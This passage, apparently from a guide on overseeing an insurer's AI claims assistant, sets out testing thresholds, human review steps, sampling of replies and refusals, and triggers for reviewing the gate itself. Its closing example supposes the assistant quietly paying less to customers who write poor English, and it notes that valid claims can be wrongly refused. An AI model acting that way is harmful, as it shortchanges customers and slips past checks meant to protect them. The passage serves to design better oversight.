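The minimum score for each type of claim would have stopped the flood problem without anyone's help, but it also creates false alarms. A model that gets 95 per cent of every type right will score below 90 per cent on a batch of 40 claims about one time in 20. With ten such batches, it would fail at least one 39 per cent of the time, and the committee that grants exceptions would soon be granting them by habit. If the insurer instead picks 200 old claims of each of ten types, the chance of failing at least one type falls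 to about 1 per cent, without making the test longer. The software then has to weight the types by how common they are to produce an accurate overall score.

The bias test no longer counts "insufficient data" as a pass. The update stops until the head of claims either gets more data or personally signs off on the gap for a fixed period. She may well sign off, but she will know which customers the test did not cover.

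The approval step changes the most. Before a new model goes live, an adjuster from another region has two days to try it on claims he chooses, and he can delay the release. The head of claims reads all 76 wrong answers. At two minutes each, this takes about two and a half hours, and she spends another half hour writing. If she does not respond within five days, the update stays on hold. Her deputy can take over only by reading the same answers.

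At $60 an hour, those 19 hours of work cost $1,140. Suppose the review catches 40 per cent of silent defects and a defect costs $75,000, about as much as the flood problem might. The review then pays for itself if more than 3.8 per cent of new models have such a defect. The chance is surely lower for a reworded greeting, which is why small changes skip the review. The definition of "small" has to be strict, or the data scientists will classify most of their changes as small and skip the review.

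Once the model is live, adjusters take turns reading the weekly sample of 100 passed replies. They also read 20 randomly chosen refusals, because the monitor does not check for valid claims that the assistant turned down. The head of claims receives a weekly page showing how many held replies actually broke a rule, how many misses the sample contained and how many seeded faults the team has caught so far, with the interval. This page replaces the simple count of held replies she used to receive.

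Any of the following should lead the insurer to review the gate itself, and not only the update or reply in question:

- The sample from the band between 0.6 and 0.8 contains four or more misses in one week. If the usual average is 1.2, chance alone would produce this about once in 30 weeks.
- The score for any type of claim differs from the head of claims' prediction by more than ten points.
- The insurer reverses three refusals of the same kind on appeal within a month.
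- The committee grants exceptions to more than one update in ten.
- The assistant receives new powers, such as settling larger claims.
- A year has passed since the last review.

Someone who neither built the gate nor depends on its results should lead the review, and that person must be free to remove steps as well as add them. Otherwise each incident will add another form, and the head of claims will again be clicking through a page of boxes. For example, if she has learned nothing from the predictions in a year, the insurer should drop them and use the time to read through errors.

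It is easy to design a pipeline that catches a known fault, so a better trial is a fault that the new checks were not built for. Suppose the assistant pays less to customers who write poor English. No test compares their payments with other customers', the monitor has no rule about them, and each payment looks reasonable alone. The adjuster from another region might notice if he happened to try such claims. An adjuster who decides ten claims a month unaided might also notice if she found that her amounts were higher than the assistant's. The insurer has given several people a chance to see the problem, but it could still take them months.
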